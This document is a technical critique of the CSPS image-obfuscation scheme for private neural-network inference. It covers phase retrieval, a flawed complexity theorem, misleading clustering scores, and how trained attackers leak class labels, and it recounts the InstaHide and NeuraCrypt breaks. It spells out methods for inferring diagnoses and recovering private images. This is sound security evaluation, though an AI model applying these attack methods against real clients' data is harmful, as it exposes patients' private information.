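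The HRR encoding looks like noise even though it contains half the information about the image, because most of what people recognize in a picture depends on the Fourier angles, which CSPS hides. *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks* (Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling, 2021) demonstrates this. Replacing an image's angles with random ones while keeping its Fourier magnitudes, which is the same operation as HRR binding with a projected secret, made the image unrecognizable. Randomizing the magnitudes while keeping the angles left the image clear apart from some cloudy patches.

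Recovering an image from its magnitudes alone is a problem in physics called phase retrieval ("phase" means the angle). Cameras and X-ray detectors record the strength of light waves but not their phase, and in some kinds of imaging they record the object's Fourier magnitudes. According to *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (Bendory, Beinert and Eldar, 2017), the problem dates back to 1952 and played a key role in the discovery of the structure of DNA.

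Some ambiguity always remains, because shifting an image, turning it by 180 degrees or reversing the sign of every pixel leaves the magnitudes unchanged. Researchers call these ambiguities trivial because the object is still recognizable. Other solutions can look nothing like the original. Bendory and colleagues give the example of the rows (1, 0, −2, 0, −2) and (1 − √3, 0, 1, 0, 1 + √3), which have identical magnitudes. A row of *N* numbers can have up to 2<sup>*N*−2</sup> solutions that differ in more than trivial ways.

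By contrast, almost all two-dimensional images are determined by their Fourier magnitudes up to the trivial ambiguities, but only if the measurement is fine enough. *When deep denoising meets iterative phase retrieval* (2020) gives the requirement as more than twice as many samples as pixels in each dimension. Measuring this finely is equivalent to surrounding the image with a wide black border before taking the Fourier transform. The border helps the solver because many of the pixels are then known to be zero.

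CSPS adds no such border. The server gets only 32 by 32 magnitudes for each color of a 32 by 32 image, and nearly half of those are duplicates. *Phase Retrieval* (2015) calls this version of the problem "very ill-posed", since any choice of angles gives a different image with the correct magnitudes. The encoding is one of these images. The theorem about two-dimensional images therefore does not apply to CSPS, and an attacker needs other information about the photo to choose among the candidates.

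Classical algorithms use simple facts, such as that pixels are not negative. They start with random angles, compute the corresponding image, correct the pixels that break the rules, transform the corrected image, put the measured magnitudes back and repeat. Without the finer measurement they usually fail. A neural network can learn much more about what images look like. Uelwer and colleagues trained a chain of five networks to reconstruct images of 28 by 28 pixels from 28 by 28 magnitudes. They made their training examples by computing the magnitudes of ordinary images, and they scored the results by structural similarity, for which 1 means a perfect copy. After correcting for shifts and 180-degree turns, they got the following scores:

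| Images | Classical algorithm | Chain of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Clothing | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Cursive Japanese characters | 0.34 | 0.65 |

These networks take as input exactly what a server can compute from an HRR encoding of an MNIST digit. If the client scales its pixels the same way, the magnitudes are the same, so the reconstructions should be as good as those in the table. Approximate recovery of handwritten digits therefore looks likely.

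These results may not carry over to photographs, because digits are small, simple and mostly black, and the networks had been trained on thousands of others like them. *A Closer Look at Reference Learning for Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2021) includes a test on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 photos without the finer measurement. The mean squared error was 0.035, or a typical error of about 0.19 per pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1. (The error on SVHN was lower, at 0.014, but the size of such errors also depends on how much contrast the images have.) For comparison, the classical algorithm in the table had an error of 0.044 on MNIST, where it failed to recover most of the digits. Color makes reconstruction harder because each color has its own secret and the attacker has to align three separate reconstructions. However, the three usually resemble each other closely, which a trained network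 could exploit, and image-generating models contain far more information about photographs than the networks of 2021. An experiment would be needed to show how well a current model could reconstruct a CSPS photo.

An attacking server may be able to tell whether an encoding shows a melanoma without having the original photo. It could train a classifier on the magnitudes of ordinary labeled skin photos. It would not need examples of secrets or encodings, because an encoding has the same magnitudes as its photo.

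### The theorem about linear learners

Alam and colleagues offer one mathematical argument that encodings are hard to learn from. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an attacker who has *n* encodings with correct labels and trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the encoding by a weight and adds up the results. The theorem gives this learning problem a Rademacher complexity of O(*n*), from which they conclude that the problem is "likely not linearly learnable". They present the theorem as evidence that CSPS avoids the weakness that made InstaHide breakable.

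Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a label σ<sub>*i*</sub> of 1 or −1, find the weights *w* that match these labels best, and average the result over all the coin tosses. For linear classifiers with weights of length at most 1 and encodings *x̂*<sub>*i*</sub>, the formula is:

(1/*n*) E<sub>σ</sub> [ max<sub>‖*w*‖ ≤ 1</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w* · *x̂*<sub>*i*</sub> ]

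If this number is small, the family cannot fit noise, so a classifier that does well on the training examples will probably also do well on new ones. There is no such assurance when the number is large.

The proof treats binding as a rotation, so applying one set of weights *w* to *n* encodings is the same as applying *n* differently rotated copies of *w* to the original images. The next step maximizes over the weights for each image separately, although the attacker cannot choose them separately because they all come from the same *w*. Allowing a separate choice can only raise the maximum, so the result is an upper bound. The last line also drops the factor 1/*n*, which makes the bound *n* times the length of the longest image. The same argument with the factor kept gives a bound equal to that length.

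The true value is much lower. The best *w* points in the direction of Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ<sub>*i*</sub>*x̂*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the maximum equals the length of that sum. With random signs, the average length is at most the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the encodings, and HRR binding preserves lengths. The complexity is therefore at most 1/√*n* times the length of the longest image. For 50,000 images of length 1, this bound is 0.0045, while the theorem's expression gives 50,000. The same bound applies to the images before encoding.

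The theorem only bounds the complexity from above, so it does not show that learning is hard. An argument for hardness would need the complexity to be high, and even that would not be enough. High complexity would remove one guarantee that learning succeeds, but networks large enough to fit random labels can still make good predictions on new data.

A better argument that this attacker fails is that a secret *s* and its negative −*s* are equally likely, so an image is equally likely to produce an encoding or its negative. The sum *w* · *x̂* is then positive as often as it is negative, whatever the image shows, and a rule that separates two classes by the sign of this sum is right half the time. This argument doesn't cover an attacker who can also compare the sum with a threshold other than zero. For the images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), the numbers in the encoding add up to 1 or −1 for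 the first and 2 or −2 for the second. An attacker who answers "second image" whenever the total exceeds 1.5 is always right about the first image and right half the time about the second, which makes 75% overall.

Squaring the total before comparing it raises this to 100%, because squaring removes the sign and leaves 1 or 4. The secret does not affect the other squared Fourier magnitudes either, so a linear classifier trained on the squared magnitudes of encodings is the same classifier, with the same accuracy, as one trained on those of the original photos. The theorem does not cover an attacker who computes these magnitudes first, because each is a sum of products of two numbers from the encoding and so is not a linear function of it.

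## Clustering tests and trained attackers

Alam and colleagues also attacked CSPS experimentally. Clustering algorithms found almost nothing in the encodings or in the server's outputs. However, a neural network trained on labeled examples correctly classified 43% of CIFAR-10 photos from their encodings, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two attempts to recover the photos produced nothing recognizable.

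### The clustering test

In the attack that Alam and colleagues consider realistic, the server has no labels and does not know the task. It has collected the outputs of many predictions, and the attack relies on images of the same class producing similar outputs. A clustering algorithm sorts the outputs into groups without using labels. If the groups matched the classes, the server could estimate how common each class is and see which images share a class.

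Alam and colleagues tried five clustering algorithms. K-means places several centers among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest center and moves each center to the middle of its group. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) fits overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the points. Spectral clustering links similar points in a graph and cuts the graph into groups. Birch merges nearby points into small groups and then combines those. HDBSCAN finds dense regions and treats the points outside them as outliers.

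Every algorithm except HDBSCAN needs the number of groups in advance. A real server would have to guess this number, because the size of the output does not reveal how many classes there are. Alam and colleagues supplied the true number, which favors the attacker and rules out a wrong guess as the reason for a failure.

They scored the results with the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which compares pairs of points. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, writes it as

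ARI = (*T* − *AB*/*M*) / (½(*A* + *B*) − *AB*/*M*)

Here *M* is the total number of pairs, *A* is the number of pairs in the same class, *B* is the number in the same cluster, and *T* is the number in both the same class and the same cluster. *AB*/*M* is the expected value of *T* by chance.

For example, an algorithm might sort three photos of melanomas and three of harmless moles into two clusters, one with two melanomas and the other with the remaining four photos. Of the 15 pairs of photos, 6 share a class, 7 share a cluster and 4 share both. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs that share both, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32, or 32%.

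The usual baseline for "chance" keeps the cluster sizes fixed and shuffles the points among them at random, as *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains. A score of 0 is the average over all such shuffles, so a clustering can score slightly below 0.

These are the ARI scores for CSPS, in percent:

| Data and algorithm | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
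|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, k-means | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Outputs, spectral | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Outputs, GMM | 1.28 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Outputs, Birch | 1.51 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Outputs, HDBSCAN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Encodings, k-means | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Encodings, GMM | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
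| Encodings, Birch | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Encodings, HDBSCAN | 0.00 | −0.24 | 1.23 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The highest scores are 1.51% on outputs and 1.23% on encodings. Alam and colleagues conclude that the model leaks minimal label information.

Some of the entries are not informative. HDBSCAN classified almost all the outputs as outliers, and a clustering with a single group scores 0 whatever the data contain. Spectral clustering has no scores for encodings because it was still running after several days. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the encodings, although in their scheme the encodings and outputs are the same size.

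### What a score near zero can hide

The ARI is an average over all pairs of points, so it can be close to zero when some people have lost their privacy completely. Suppose that a server holds 1,000 photos, 100 from each of ten classes. It picks out 20 melanoma photos with certainty and puts the other 980 photos in one large cluster. The counts are:

| Quantity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All pairs (*M*) | 499,500 |
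| Same class (*A*) | 49,500 |
| Same cluster (*B*) | 479,900 |
| Same class and cluster (*T*) | 47,900 |
| Expected by chance (*AB*/*M*) | 47,558 |

The ARI is 342 / 217,142, or about 0.16%. That is lower than the score of k-means on CIFAR-10 outputs, yet the server has the diagnoses of 20 patients. Even if it isolated all 100 melanoma photos without error, the score would be only 4.7%.

Large clusters dominate the ARI because they contain most of the pairs of points, so the score can miss differences in small clusters. Gates gives an example with 100 points in classes of 60, 20 and 20. In one comparison, a cluster consists of exactly the 20 members of a small class. In another, the corresponding cluster contains only 8 of them. Both comparisons have an ARI of 0.342, but their mutual information, which measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its class, is 0.568 in the first and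 0.207 in the second.

The same problem affects other privacy tests. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) studies attacks that try to tell whether a particular image was in a model's training data. It describes an absurd defense that publishes whether one chosen person was in the data and protects everyone else. This defense passes the standard tests if the dataset includes enough people. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 models, an attack with a 0.1% false-alarm rate detected 4% of the training images overall but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images tended to be mislabeled or unusual, such as a boat on land. CSPS probably protects photos unevenly too, since a photo with an unusual average color is easy to pick out.

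The ARI also makes weak but widespread leaks look smaller than they are. Suppose that an attacker sorts images into *K* equally common classes, names the right class with probability *p*, and spreads its errors evenly over the other classes. If its answers are treated as clusters, then for a large collection the formula simplifies to

ARI ≈ ((*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*))²

The fraction inside the brackets is the attacker's gain over guessing, as a share of the largest possible gain. Squaring makes a small fraction much smaller. With ten classes, an ARI of 1.51% corresponds to an accuracy of about 21%, twice the rate of guessing. Real clusters are less regular than this, so the conversion is only a rough guide, but it shows that an attacker can still learn a non-negligible amount when the ARI is at most 1.5%.

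### Why distances reveal so little

Clustering the encodings has a more basic problem. The algorithms depend mainly on the distances between points, and the random secrets remove nearly all the useful information from those distances. For two encodings *u* and *v*, the squared distance is

‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2 *u* · *v*

HRR binding preserves length, so the first two terms depend only on the brightness and contrast of the two images. Only the last term could depend on whether the images resemble each other. But the client draws a separate secret for each encoding, and every secret is as likely as its negative, so *u* · *v* is zero on average, even if *u* and *v* encode the same photo. On average, two encodings of one photo are as far apart as encodings of two different photos of the same length.

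In any single case, the last term is usually small as well. *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations* (2022) states that two random vectors with many dimensions are almost certainly close to perpendicular, which makes *u* · *v* small compared with their lengths. *Hyperseed* (2021) describes binding as moving a vector to a random part of the space, and adds that binding a set of vectors to the same random vector preserves the similarities among them. Clustering could therefore work if a client reused its secret, but CSPS draws a new one each time, which destroys these similarities.

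The rule has one exception in CSPS. Binding can only keep or reverse the sign of an image's average brightness, so two encodings of bright photos may be far from orthogonal. This does not help the clustering algorithms, because the sign comes from the secret. A color photo has three averages, one each for red, green and blue, and the secret gives each a random sign. The most obvious groups among the encodings may therefore be the eight sign combinations, which are unrelated to the classes. These signs are a possible cause of the eight groups that Alam and colleagues saw, but could not explain, in plots of the unbound outputs for their color datasets.

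In the earlier four-pixel example, encodings of different images can be closer together than encodings of the same image. The image (1, 1, 0, 0) can have the encodings (0, 1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, −1), which are a distance of 2 apart. The image (1, 0, 0, 0) can have the encoding (0, 1, 0, 0), which is only 1 away from (0, 1, 1, 0). An algorithm that groups the closest points would therefore put encodings of different images together and separate two encodings of the same image. Yet the Fourier magnitudes of each encoding identify its image.

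A server that knows how binding works could therefore compute the magnitudes and cluster those instead. The clustering scores would be the same as for the magnitudes of the original photos, so the secret would give no protection against this attack. Alam and colleagues do not report such a test. The classes look randomly mixed in their plots of the outputs, but these plots have a similar weakness because the plotting method, UMAP, arranges points according to which others are nearby.

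A more extreme example of a distance-based test missing a leak comes from work on language models. In *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, Roopa and Roopa (2026) disguised the vectors that represent the words of a prompt. Matching each disguised vector to the nearest known one failed for 59.7% of the word pieces in a test set, but an attack that first removed the directions in which the disguise moves the vectors recovered all 2,794 word pieces. Aerni and colleagues found smaller gaps of the same kind in five defenses for training data. Using attacks adapted to each defense and aimed at the most exposed images, they measured roughly ten times as much leakage as standard tests had.

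### Trained attackers

Alam and colleagues also trained neural networks to attack CSPS. These attackers know everything except the secrets, and they have the training images with their correct labels. One attacker learned to predict the class from the server's output, and another learned to predict it from the encoding:

| Dataset | Simple guessing | Attack on outputs | Attack on encodings | Client with the secret |
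|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 10% | 19.72% | 81.23% | 98.51% |
| SVHN | 19.59% | 21.13% | 39.61% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12.91% | 43.40% | 78.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 2.66% | 16.58% | 48.84% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1% | 4.68% | 16.00% | 40.99% |

On SVHN, always answering "1" is right 19.59% of the time. Alam and colleagues instead use a baseline of 10% and describe the attack on outputs as 2.1 times better than guessing. The attack beats the more suitable 19.59% baseline by only about 1.5 percentage points, so CSPS does better here than they claim.

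The outputs hide most of the class information. The attacker was a new network, trained after the U-Net was finished, so the protection extends beyond the adversary the U-Net was trained to defeat. The protection is incomplete, however. The CIFAR-10 attacker's accuracy was 2.91 percentage points above the 10% expected from guessing, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance, since random variation with 10,000 test images is about 0.3 points. An attacker given several outputs for each image, made with different secrets, did slightly better on MNIST but not on the other datasets.

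On outputs, the clustering scores and the trained attackers roughly agree. An accuracy of 19.72% on MNIST would correspond to an ARI of about 1.2%, close to the 1.28% that k-means achieved. The squaring in the ARI explains much of why the trained attacker's result looks like a leak and the clustering score does not.

The encodings contain a great deal of class information that k-means did not detect. On CIFAR-10 encodings, k-means had an ARI of 0.18%, while the trained attacker's accuracy was 43.40%. If the attacker's answers are treated as clusters, its ARI would be about 14%. On MNIST, it would be about 63%, compared with −0.02% for k-means.

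Protecting the outputs well does little for a client whose encodings leak information, because a server trying to learn the diagnosis can attack the encodings instead.

This attack probably succeeds because binding preserves the magnitudes. A convolutional layer can respond to waves of a particular width and direction, and later layers can measure the strength of that response across the whole image. Binding shifts the waves but leaves their strength unchanged, so a network can learn to measure features that the secret does not affect, even without a built-in Fourier transform.

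Other research shows that networks rely heavily on such features in ordinary images. In one example from *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the Fourier angles of a picture of a revolver with the magnitudes of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. People still saw a revolver, but a neural network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. An encoding that looks like noise to a person can therefore contain a signal that a network can use.

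How much the server learns depends on how far the attacker's accuracy is above guessing. The attacker achieves 80% of the client's gain over guessing on MNIST, 49% on CIFAR-10, and 29% on SVHN, the lowest figure. Alam and colleagues emphasize that the attacker does worse than the client and that even a linear model can reach 92% on ordinary MNIST images. These comparisons show that binding makes classification harder, but they don't measure how much the server learns.

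### Success in the distinguishing game

The accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be converted into a success rate in the distinguishing game. In a simple version of the game, the client tosses a coin to choose between two classes, such as cats and trucks, and encodes a random photo from the chosen class. The attacker runs its trained network on the encoding. If the network outputs "cat" or "truck", the attacker gives that answer. Otherwise, the attacker tosses a coin.

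Suppose that the network's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. It then names the right class 43.4% of the time, the other class in the game 6.3% of the time and an irrelevant class 50.3% of the time. The attacker wins in the first case, loses in the second and wins half the time in the third, which gives

43.4% + ½ × 50.3% ≈ 69%

If the errors are uneven, the attacker does worse on pairs of classes that the network often confuses and better on others, but the average over all 45 pairs is still 69%. The same calculation gives about 90% for MNIST encodings, about 52% for CIFAR-10 outputs, and about 55% for MNIST outputs.

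These figures are lower bounds because the calculation uses only the network's top answer, although its scores for the two relevant classes would also help the attacker. In the full game, the attacker can choose the exact photos and then win almost every round by comparing magnitudes.

Repeated encodings of a photo may help this attacker less than they would if its guesses were independent. All the encodings have the same magnitudes, so a network that guesses wrong from them once is likely to make the same mistake again.

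### Attempts to recover the image

Alam and colleagues tried two reconstruction attacks. The first searches for a secret that makes the unbound image look realistic. The attacker starts with a guess *ŝ*, unbinds the encoding with it and compares the result with real photos using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the average and spread of the features that a network trained to recognize objects extracts from two collections of images. The attacker then adjusts *ŝ* step by step to reduce the distance. On all five datasets, the search produced images that did not resemble the originals.

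The attack is a form of phase retrieval, since only the angles of the secret are unknown. A small color photo has about 1,500 angles. Step-by-step searches easily get stuck in such problems because many wrong combinations of angles score better than all similar combinations. FID is also a poor guide for recovering one photo, because it was designed to compare collections of images.

The MNIST results suggest that the problem was the search itself. Uelwer and colleagues' networks, which turn magnitudes into images without searching for angles, reconstructed most handwritten digits. If the FID search fails on digits that another method can recover from the same information, its failure on photographs is weak evidence that photographs are safe.

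In the second attack, Alam and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, to predict the secret from an encoding. They trained it on encodings with known secrets to minimize the squared error of its predictions. This attack also failed to produce meaningful results.

The choice of target makes the task unnecessarily hard. All the secret's Fourier coefficients have the same magnitude, so errors in any of them count equally, but a few low-frequency waves account for most of what is visible in a photo. A prediction that was right about those waves and wrong about the rest could reveal the picture and still have a large squared error. Also, when several secrets fit an encoding almost equally well, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which may resemble none of them. An attacker who trained the network to predict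 the image, or just its class, would avoid much of this difficulty.

Alam and colleagues say that no baseline is possible for these attacks, because without CSPS the server receives the photo itself. They could still have tested the attacks' strength, for example by giving the attacker most of the secret's angles and measuring how many of the rest it found. An attack that could not find even a few missing angles would provide almost no evidence about CSPS's security.

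*PrivDNN* (2026), a more recent scheme that encrypts part of a network, includes a check of this kind. Its client multiplies intermediate values by random numbers before the server sees them. An autoencoder recovered images from the unprotected values but not from the protected ones. This shows that the protection stopped a working attack, but it does not rule out an attack that makes better use of whatever the multiplication leaves unchanged. *Breaking Euston* (2026) describes such an attack on a different scheme, which hides its inputs by adding a mask. The attack relied on structure that the mask left intact, so it recovered CIFAR-100 images however large the mask was.

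Even if attacks convincingly failed to reconstruct photos, the photos' classes could still be exposed. *Privacy Blur* (2025) notes that an attacker may be able to tell which of a few options an obfuscation conceals even when the obfuscation can't be reversed. CSPS is an example. The inversion attacks produced no recognizable CIFAR-10 photos, but a trained network could name a photo's class far more often than chance.

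### Whether the attackers are too strong

Alam and colleagues argue that the trained attackers are unrealistically powerful, because CSPS is meant to hide what kind of task the network performs and an attacker with labeled training data already knows the task. In their view, the attacks test the scheme beyond its purpose, and the attackers' lower accuracy compared with the client's is additional evidence in its favor.

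Testing a defense against an attacker stronger than the expected one is reasonable, because if the stronger attacker fails, a weaker one using the same method should fail too. This argument supports the claim that outputs are protected, since the attackers gained little there, but not the claim that encodings are protected, since the attacker gained a lot. An attacker's success under generous conditions might not carry over to realistic ones, but it is not evidence that the defense works.

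The conditions also favor the attacker less than they seem to. Cryptography normally assumes that an attacker knows everything except the secret. The attacker does need labeled encodings, but it can make as many as it wants by binding labeled public images to secrets it draws itself. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) includes a similar attacker among the threats to its own scheme, one that runs the obfuscation on a public dataset and trains a model to reverse it. To attack the outputs of CSPS, the server can pass the encodings it made through the U-Net, which it already has.

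The server needs a good guess about the task, which gives the defense some force. A server that knows nothing about its client cannot tell which labels to use, and Alam and colleagues rightly point out that the same images can be sorted into classes in more than one way. Public images might also differ from the client's, which would lower the attacker's accuracy. The published attackers trained on the same datasets as the network they attacked, so 43.40% may be too high an estimate for a server that has to find its own data.

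But a server often knows the task. The operator of the skin clinic's server can look up the name on the account and see what the clinic's app does. Even without a name, the operator could train attackers for several likely tasks. And if secrecy depends on the server never learning the network's purpose, a single leaked document or job advertisement could expose every encoded photo the server has stored, even if each photo was encoded with a new secret.

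Alam and colleagues also claim that CSPS does more than hide the task. They write that their results on encodings show "a strong level of individual protection", which is a claim about each photo. In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, they list "Prevent data and model theft" among their objectives. An attacker who can name the class of 81% of handwritten digits, or 43% of small photos, is relevant to both. The clustering test could not have detected this attacker's advantage on encodings, yet their 2024 paper again uses clustering scores to compare the security of different bindings.

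## How InstaHide and NeuraCrypt were broken

A trained network can detect similarities between encodings that ordinary distance measures don't reveal. Attackers used such networks to break two earlier image obfuscation schemes, InstaHide in 2020 and NeuraCrypt in 2021. In both attacks, the initial comparisons were often wrong, but combining many of them gave almost perfect results. Both schemes were designed mainly to protect training data. CSPS protects the images that a client sends for prediction, so only part of this history applies to it.

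### How InstaHide hid an image

Several hospitals may want to train a network together without showing anyone their patients' scans. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed blending each private image with other images, flipping the signs of random pixels and training on the result. In the version they considered more secure, two of the *k* images in a blend are private and the rest come from a large public collection:

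*x̃* = σ ⊙ (λ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>*k*</sub>*p*<sub>*k*−2</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the private images and the *p*s are the public ones. The weights λ are random and add up to 1, and the mask σ has a random 1 or −1 for every number in the image. Suppose the four images have the values 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4 at one pixel, with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The blended value is 0.16, and half the time the mask turns it into −0.16. InstaHide also blends the labels of the two private images, so a cat with weight 0.4 and a truck with weight 0.3 give the label "0.4 cat, 0.3 truck".

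InstaHide re-encoded every private image in each round of training, with new partner images, weights and signs. Huang and colleagues called these choices a one-time key and compared the mask to XOR. The comparison would be exact if every blended pixel were either 1 or −1, but real pixels also differ in magnitude, which the mask does not change. Huang and colleagues themselves noted that flipping signs at random is equivalent to keeping only the absolute values.

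InstaHide's designers also knew that blending was not enough by itself. Without the mask, two blends that share an image are more alike on average than two that do not. An attacker can therefore collect the blends that contain a particular image and average them, which mostly cancels out the other images. The designers added the mask to prevent this attack. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reports their claim that breaking the full scheme would take on the order of |*P*|<sup>*k*</sup> steps, where |*P*| is the number of public images. With a million public images and *k* = 6, that is 10<sup>36</sup> steps. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

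To encourage attacks, Huang and colleagues released a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images, with *k* = 6. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour.

### Finding encodings that share an image

Carlini and colleagues first took the absolute value of every number in the encodings, which removed the mask. They then trained a neural network to predict whether two encodings share a private image. They could make unlimited training examples by running InstaHide on their own images. The network was right on 91% of pairs it had not seen before.

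The network is not accurate enough to use directly. In the challenge, each private image appears in 100 encodings and each encoding contains two private images, so an encoding shares an image with about 200 of the other 4,999. If the network misclassifies 9% of both related and unrelated pairs, it will correctly link an encoding to about 180 others and wrongly link it to about 430, so about 70% of the links will be false.

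Comparing an encoding with a group of encodings is much more reliable than comparing it with just one. Suppose an attacker already has 12 encodings that all contain the same photo of a dog. A new encoding that also contains this photo should match about 11 of the 12, and an unrelated one should match about 1. These two cases are easy to tell apart even if the matching errors are not fully independent.

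Carlini and colleagues built a group starting from each of the 5,000 encodings, repeatedly adding the encoding most similar to all the members so far. Many of the groups were near-duplicates, so they used k-means to sort them into 100 clusters by how many members they shared, and kept one group from each cluster. A second network then compared each encoding with four members of a group at once. It was right 96% of the time, which cut the error rate by about half.

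The last step in sorting the encodings is to assign each one to the private images it contains. Every encoding contains exactly two private images, and every private image appears in exactly 100 encodings, which makes 10,000 assignments in total. A standard algorithm called minimum-cost flow finds the assignments that satisfy both counts and give the closest overall resemblance between the encodings and the groups for their assigned images. This often rules out a false link that looks convincing by itself, because the image already has 100 better candidates.

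### Recovering the pictures

Once the encodings are sorted, simply averaging the absolute values of those that share an image gives a noisy but recognizable picture. Carlini and colleagues got a better one by solving for all 100 images together. They could read most of the blending weights from the published labels. (If both private images had the same label, they assumed equal weights.)

Without the mask, recovering the private images would be an ordinary least-squares problem. Each pixel position has 100 unknown values, one for each private image, and 5,000 equations, one for each encoding. Each equation sets the encoded value equal to a weighted sum of two unknowns plus the contribution of the public images, which the attack treats as noise. Least squares finds the values that minimize the total squared error.

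The mask complicates this because the attacker knows only the size of each encoded value. The problem becomes finding the values *z* that minimize

‖ |*Uz*| − |*y*| ‖

where *U* contains the blending weights and *y* contains the encoded values at that position. There is no simple formula for the answer, so Carlini and colleagues used gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. In their tests on CIFAR images, this step took about a minute.

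The formula comes from Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images*, whose first author is a different Huang. They proved that if the images are random noise, a number of encodings proportional to *n* log *n* is enough to recover all *n* private images exactly. But their algorithm has to try every combination of signs, which takes exponential time. They also proved that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can solve this step in every case. That hardness result did not protect InstaHide, because the attacker only needed good approximate answers for ordinary pictures.

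The challenge did not include the original images, so Carlini and colleagues checked their results by exploiting a flaw in the software. InstaHide's code drew its random choices from a general-purpose generator with only 2<sup>32</sup> possible starting points, and testing all of them took 120 hours of processor time. The right one revealed every mask and weight, and the images they recovered with these confirmed the main attack. Better software would fix this flaw but would not stop the main attack. CSPS clients also need a cryptographic random number generator, or a server could search for their secrets in the same way.

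### One encoding per image

InstaHide could supposedly be made more secure by blending more images or by publishing fewer encodings of each image. Blending more images helps the attacker, because the sum of many public images behaves more like random noise and averages out better. If only one encoding of each image is published, the attacker has nothing to group.

Carlini and colleagues designed a separate attack for that case, but it requires the attacker to know more. First, they trained a network to restore the signs of a blend from its absolute values, much as other networks add color to black-and-white photos. To train it, the attacker must know what kinds of images the private and public collections contain. The network usually restored most of the signs, which was enough to make the contents of the blend visible.

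The second step requires the exact collection of public images. The attacker compares the restored blend with every public image, subtracts the most similar one and repeats until only the private image remains. Carlini and colleagues tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 photos, each blended with three out of 9,900 public images. They identified all three in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. There are about 160 billion ways to choose three images from 9,900, but the attack needs only about 30,000 comparisons because it finds the images one at a time.

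They could not use this attack on the challenge because its public images had not been released. If a client kept the public images secret and encoded each private image only once, the published attacks would recover much less. Security would then depend on hiding images that InstaHide's design treats as public.

### NeuraCrypt's random network

NeuraCrypt's designers wanted hospitals to be able to publish X-rays for anyone to train on, along with their diagnoses. Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, replaced blending with a neural network whose weights are random and known only to the hospital. It encodes an X-ray in four steps:

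1. It cuts the X-ray into 256 square patches and passes each through the same random layers.
2. It adds a position code to each patch, a list of random numbers that depends on where the patch was in the image.
3. It passes each patch through a final random layer, which produces 2,048 numbers per patch.
4. It shuffles the patches into a new random order for each X-ray.

A hospital uses the same weights and position codes for all its X-rays, because otherwise a model could not learn from them. Encoding barely reduced accuracy, which Yala and colleagues measured as the chance that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one (guessing gives 50%). With encoded X-rays from two hospitals that used different secret networks, the average over five diagnoses was 82%, the same as for a similar model trained on the original X-rays.

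Yala and colleagues proved perfect privacy for an ideal encoder that replaces each image with a random image of the same diagnosis. A hospital could build such an encoder only if it already knew the diagnosis for every possible image. They stressed that the proof does not cover NeuraCrypt itself, whose privacy they could only test.

In one test, NeuraCrypt's designers gave an attacker the X-rays and their encodings without revealing which belonged together. The attacker tried to train a copy of the secret network by matching the overall distribution of its outputs to that of the encodings. This worked against a simple linear encoder, but against NeuraCrypt the copy's error was over four times that of a baseline that always predicts the average encoding. In another test, the attacker knew which encoding belonged to each X-ray. The copy's error fell to a quarter of the baseline's, and the designers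 concluded that NeuraCrypt cannot withstand such an attacker.

NeuraCrypt has two published challenges. In the first, the attacker gets a set of X-rays and their encodings in random order and has to match them up. In the second, the attacker gets the encodings without the original X-rays, plus X-rays of other patients, and has to work out the secret network.

### From a 2% match to a complete one

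Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved the first challenge, matching all 14,643 X-rays correctly in under six hours on one machine. They started by comparing single patches:

| Stage of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a patch and an encoded patch belong together | 70% to 80% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Deciding whether an X-ray and an encoding belong together | about 98% |
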